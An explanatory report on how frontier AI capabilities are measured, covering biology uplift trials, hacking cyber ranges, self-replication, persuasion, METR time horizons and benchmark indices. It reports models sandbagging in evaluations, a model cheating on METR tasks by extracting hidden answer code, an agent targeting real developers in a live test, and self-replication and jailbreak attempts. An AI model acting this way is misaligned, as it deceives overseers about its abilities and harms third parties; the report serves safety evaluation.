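The best-known question-based test in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in laboratory work. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

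Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, and METR reports that it did better than 94% of the experts. But o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong, and a beginner who follows a wrong answer may not know what went wrong when the experiment fails, while a virologist who made the same mistake may recognise it.

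Models also do well on agent tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave eight leading models practical jobs in molecular biology, such as designing DNA sequences and programming laboratory robots, and compared their results with 175 hours of work by human experts. The agents matched or exceeded the experts, and the researchers checked one of the tasks in a laboratory. These tasks are closer to real work than answering questions is, but a person or robot still has to carry out what the agent designs.

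AI also helps beginners with computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on questions and programming tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still failed most of the time. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

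### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of its kind, which tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a harmless virus.

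All the participants could use the internet. The 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers about biology. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. They had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

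Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them. AI seemed to help with parts of the work, though. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group.

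After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Suppose a novice attacker had a 10% chance of getting through the laboratory stage without AI. With AI, the chance would be 14% at the central estimate and 26% at the top of the range. An increase to 14% would not change the risk much, but an increase to 26% could matter if many people tried.

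The trial's designers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology, who also expected much more success than there was. They forecast 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as the one the forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

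The only comparable laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI and weapons of mass destruction, lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. Another, with ten participants, had results that tended to favour AI but was too small to be conclusive.

### Why beginners gained so little from models that beat experts

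Experts write the test questions, so the questions already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A beginner has to notice what matters, describe it and decide whether to believe the reply. Suppose a task depends on five choices and the model gives good advice on each 80% of the time. A beginner who follows all of the advice gets all five choices right only 33% of the time. An expert who corrects three-quarters of the model's mistakes gets all five right 77% of the time.

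Some of the work also depends on what biologists call "tacit knowledge", which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

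Poor use of the models may have contributed. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The other possibility is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 give better advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, that obstacle is already shrinking, whereas better models would do little to overcome a lack of manual skill. A trial with current models would be needed to show how much the better advice helps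 novices in the laboratory.

Mak and several SecureBio colleagues also doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view, because more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. Yet very few people in either group managed all three central tasks, so the whole sequence may remain hard even if the individual skills are easy to pick up.

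The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But an attacker with more than eight weeks, some training or a partner might do better than the participants did.

### Experts, and the problem of comparing results

Novice trials reveal little about how much AI helps people who already have the skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that governments and similarly equipped groups may gain relatively less from AI because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the novice trial, considers trials with expert teams much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define when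 the task is to invent something new.

Results from different kinds of study are also less comparable than they look. In addition to the 4.16-fold gain on computer tasks and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, there are the gains from Anthropic's 2025 trials, which were 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly. A multiple can also mislead when it is given without the underlying success rates. A rise from 5% to 17% more than triples the success rate but adds 12 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies it by 1.6 but adds 30 points.

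A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to write a laboratory plan using either its new model Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. This design measures how much danger Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. If both models helped novices a great deal, the trial would find no difference between them. Reflection did not test the plans in a laboratory, and the trial had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

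Good trials are scarce more because of the time they take than because of their cost. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models appeared while the non-profit Active Site was running its trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading question tests. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what the results of quicker tests mean.

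### Hacking in April 2026

Computer networks are much easier to simulate than laboratories, and a model can attack a network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute began testing hacking ability in 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time a year later.

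A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so the institute built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

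Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. The institute said this does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck earlier, on the range's ordinary office computers. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

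### The December 2026 result

The institute designed its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer as a test. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike on earlier ranges, the builders did not leave a route in for models to find.

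The institute published its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's two Astra models took over the network without human help in every run that finished.

| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Hardened |
| Planted route in | Yes | No |
| Best result | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |
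| Other results | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |
| People defending the network | None | None |

The model may still fail sometimes despite succeeding in all 12 attempts, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same streak. But the change since April is far too large to be luck. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 60 attempts.

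How the models got in may be more important than how often, because a model that can only repeat known attacks is much less dangerous to a network that has fixed the known flaws. These models had only the goal of gaining administrator control of the company's research systems. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the defences worked, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before.

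A router error in the test set-up made the task easier by letting the models reach protected systems inside the network without first breaking into the computers on its edge. The models still had no passwords, but they effectively started as an intruder with a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about what they can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get into one. Being able to attack from inside is dangerous enough, because attackers often gain a foothold by other means, such as a stolen password. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

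A bigger limitation is that nobody at Zero Energy was watching for intruders and responding to them, though it had automatic security software. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a good security team time to notice something, but the fastest took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. The test did not measure whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or cause lasting damage, all of which an attack on a country's hospitals would require.

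The test network also differed from a real company's in ways that made attacks easier in some respects and harder in others. It was small and had no cloud services or ordinary users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. The institute had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. However, the institute did not try to find the models' limits, and it describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

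### Real software, and models with their safeguards on

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large at every level except the last. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are probably only a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI. The results also show that beating Zero Energy does not mean a model can break into every system.

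Old tests can exaggerate a model's ability against new targets. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, the second score is a better guide to how the model would do against up-to-date software.

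The institute switched off OpenAI's safeguards to measure what the Astra models can do, so its results do not show what most users can get from them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, a user who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitoring could catch a user who keeps trying.

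Tests run without safeguards also indicate what anyone might be able to do once models with publicly available weights ("open models") catch up. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking, and it has since measured smaller gaps. The institute cautions that these gaps do not predict how soon open models will match the sudden gains of 2026.

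### Self-replication, persuasion and situational awareness

Testers usually divide self-replication into parts, because letting a model copy itself across the real internet would be dangerous. RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks, such as renting computers, earning money and copying a model's weights. Given ten tries at a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding in 15 of the groups, or in 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Self-replication requires all the parts, so those weaknesses mattered more than the 15 successes. Some of the parts have since been demonstrated outside simulations, as the models involved in the summer 2026 incidents obtained passwords and administrator rights on real systems.

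Researchers can test persuasion directly with randomised trials, because talking to an AI about politics is fairly safe. In the largest trial, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These conversations changed people's answers to survey questions, which is much easier than persuading an official to break the law.

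Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models in all three studies are at least a year old, and current models would probably score higher on each.

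### How tests can understate ability

A model may fail a test because the testers did not get its best performance out of it. Trying to get that performance is called elicitation, and it includes providing better tools, clearer instructions, extra training and a larger computing budget. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. The AI Security Institute expected them to do better with more tokens.

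Added software can matter as much as the model. The consulting company Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 to Claude Mythos's 80. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that pairing Sonnet 5 with inexpensive software overturned the ranking. An attacker could also add such software, so a company that tests only the bare model may think it safer than it is. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is weaker evidence than the Astra models' success. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

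Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call "sandbagging", as in the experiments where models did worse when high scores would restrict their deployment. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but passing hard ones, or read its reasoning for signs of a plan to do badly. They can also train it briefly on correct answers. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password, and found that training on a few good examples often brought the ability back without the password. A model that hid an ability without being trained to, and resisted the extra training, might be harder to catch.

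Sandbagging requires a model to know that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness does not invalidate a hacking score if the model still tries its best, but it does undermine tests of how the model chooses to behave. A model might be careful only when it thinks someone is checking, or reckless only when it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 showed the second problem during the institute's test with live internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably "genuinely real", but apparently still treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

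Making tests more realistic could help, but a hacking test with real internet access can harm real people, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Researchers can also change the model instead of the test. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The technique depends on how well researchers can identify that activity.

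### How tests can overstate danger

Success in a test can also depend on conditions that a real attacker would not have. The institute's older ranges had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could keep trying attacks that were easy to detect. Zero Energy added defensive software but had no human defenders. The institute has said it wants to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would show how much human defenders reduce the Astra models' success.

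Clean tasks cause the same problem in biology. Test questions describe experiments clearly and have definite answers, while real laboratory work produces blurred images and contradictory results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, partly because tests built from the tidy pictures in scientific papers may miss this ambiguity.

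Correcting only one kind of error can make the overall estimate worse. If a company gives a model the best tools and a large budget but leaves out defenders, the score may greatly exceed what an attacker could achieve. If it includes defenders but gives the model poor tools, the score may be far too low. An ideal test would combine strong elicitation with realistic obstacles, but the largest trials and simulations published so far each lack one of the two. The novice trial had a real laboratory but inexperienced users, and the test on Zero Energy had very capable attackers but no defenders.

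## What do task length and general benchmarks say about the remaining distance?

Tests of hacking or biology are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving overall, because researchers have to replace each test once models pass it. Two broader measures cover several years of progress. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Both help estimate how capable models are now and how fast they are improving, but neither shows how capable a model must be before a pathway to catastrophe becomes possible.

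### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as two hours long. In one eight-hour task described by the newsletter Understanding AI, programmers write special code for graphics chips to run a tool for trade executions, while keeping all its functions.

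METR then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each. A program scores the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and p is the agent's chance of success. METR fits α and β to the results. A larger β means p falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero.

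The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What a 12-hour horizon implies

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. The odds of success rise from 1 to 1 at 12 hours to 4 to 1 at 70 minutes. That is about 3.4 halvings of task length, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

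| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 18% |

The curve is shallow, so the model would complete a third of week-long tasks but would not be fully reliable on tasks of a few minutes. An 18% success rate might be enough for an attacker with many targets, but not for an AI system with only one chance to take over.

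The 19-second figure is an extrapolation, and METR does not report horizons at 99% reliability. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and such tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on accurately. Mistakes in the tests would also matter more. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

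A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts at a task would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But retrying would do little for the third that GPT-5 always failed.

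### How precise are the estimates?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced the current version of the test, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

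| Models released | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The choice of tasks explains some of the faster recent growth. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. But growth since 2024 is much faster than the long-run average in both versions of the test.

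The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR did, their speed would make the hard tasks look too short, and METR would have underestimated the growth.

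Task-length estimates are least precise for the strongest models, because few tasks remain that they cannot do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

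Cheating adds another difficulty. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It had detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes would credit the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures could underrate it, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly.

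### METR's November 2026 update

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models still doubles about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). The long tasks therefore show no clear sign of a slowdown. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so a "40-hour" task may be one that an expert thinks would take 40 hours but that nobody has completed in that time.

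METR now supplements the time horizon with other measures. One is the METR Capability Index, a general score like Epoch AI's. Others test judgement, which a program cannot easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its researchers considered none of them useful. METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

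In September, METR (2026) assessed Opus 5.5 on five tasks that combined judgement with work that a program can check. They included evaluating conceptual arguments and competing in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These tests are closer to the work of choosing a research direction, which matters for an intelligence explosion. But there are only a few of them, and the grades depend on the opinions of METR's staff, so we cannot yet estimate a growth rate from them.

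### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses a different problem. Benchmarks vary in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would reward models that took the easy ones. The index instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form, the method predicts a score like this:

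expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would be expected to score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and 27% on one with a difficulty of 160. A model with an ability of 160 would be expected to score 73% on the first benchmark and 50% on the second. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

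Epoch AI's comparison of three leading models, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), scores GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues used, Astra's four-point lead over Sol corresponds to about 75% more effective compute. Unlike hours of human work, the points have no everyday meaning, because the score combines so many kinds of test.

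### One acceleration or two?

The index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. The online post *METR Time Horizons* uses this as a check on METR's results, because the time horizon also began growing faster around then. It attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. The post forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computing power and can no longer expand so quickly.

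In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose new reasoning models took the lead. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The public index shows this even without Anthropic's internal version. Each company has therefore sped up about twofold once, and the leading edge of the industry is not moving at four times its old pace. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If so, its acceleration is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

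A different measure, loss, does show a sharp change in 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes data that OpenAI published on 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models before post-training on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a matching break.

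METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. A model could improve at that and do better on benchmarks while its loss hardly changed, or the reverse could happen. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a great deal but barely affected loss. The fall in loss is therefore a poor reason to conclude that progress in general ability has sped up by the same factor. It could still be an early sign of gains that will show up on benchmarks later, if post-training can build on the better models.

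### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

The newsletter Understanding AI calls the tasks GPT-5 could do 5,400 times "harder" than those GPT-2 could do, because they take people about three hours rather than about two seconds. This assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal increase in difficulty, which the data do not support.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimates each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compares that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks between about two and 30 minutes long, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

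This has little effect on the past trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The flat region covers only some of the tasks, while METR's calculation uses all of them. The chart is therefore still a useful record of growing ability, even where the hours attached to a model are wrong.

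The objection is stronger when people extend the line into the future. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the longest existing tasks, which take people about 30 hours. An agent that can manage a week-long project might soon manage a month-long one if month-long projects are mostly a series of week-long ones. But progress could stall there if they require something new, such as remembering why a decision made three weeks earlier turned out badly.

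The ECI does not solve this problem. Its points come from a statistical model of benchmark scores, and there is no independent way to show that going from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170. A straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, so claims of steady or exponential progress depend on the scale. A sudden change in the rate of progress is more informative. If a company's score rises by one point a month and then abruptly by two, a smooth conversion to another scale would multiply the rates just before and just after the change by the same factor, so the second would still be twice the first.

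### Tidy tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and all the tasks in its main set have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR agrees that this makes them "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people reviewed the whole piece of work than when it was graded automatically. The people it timed were also new to each project. Someone who already knew the software might finish a 12-hour task in four hours, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day and a half of an experienced employee's work.

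METR's main reply is that time horizons follow a similar trend in other fields, even if their lengths differ. It found roughly exponential growth in most of the other fields it studied, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This reply works only where longer tasks are harder for AI, because a time horizon means very little where they aren't. Nguyen and Fithian cite one study in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically useful tasks, and METR found the same for understanding videos.

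In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use to argue that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. According to Faisal's summary, the adjusted horizon at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR has not measured all the models, so Naam converted ECI scores to get these estimates, and errors in either measure could widen the gap.

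Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, this would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about seven. A tenfold gap could therefore appear without any difference in the agent's ability, but a gap of 33 or 41 times would need a further explanation.

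Epoch AI tried a more direct comparison by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Models with similar scores on a general index can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for a particular job.

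The models' mistakes were mostly failures of judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a concern for any plan to have AI check AI research. But the standard was high, and two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test shows that high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work, but it covers only one small organisation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

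### New mathematics and easy questions

AI has gone furthest beyond ordinary tests in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Previously unsolved problems now provide better evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a finite set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

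A counterexample found with Claude Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected n^2.

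These results can't be expressed as a time horizon, because there is no human completion time for a problem that people worked on for decades without solving. They show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about AI's reliability, since the public hears about the problems AI solved but not all those it attempted. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a program can check a proof.

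The unevenness is visible even between two technical subjects. On single-field versions of the ECI, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

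Small error rates add up over a long job. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each step right would complete 100 steps without an error only 5% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes do much better, which is partly why they can finish week-long software tasks. Self-correction helps less when no test or error message reveals the mistake.

About 73% of the wrong answers on the exam came from problems with visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. How much this weakness delays a pathway depends on whether people are available to help. A person working with an AI on a weapon could look at the results and describe them to it, but AI systems would have to overcome the weakness before they could run factories without people.

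## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

A model that does well on software tasks may not speed up a research team, because people still have to assign the work, check it and wait for experiments to finish. Researchers first tried to measure the effect by timing individual programmers, and later by tracking how quickly a whole company's models improve. The first trial found that AI slowed programmers down. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

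### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR's first randomised trial covered February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. The developers' misjudgement still matters because AI companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them.

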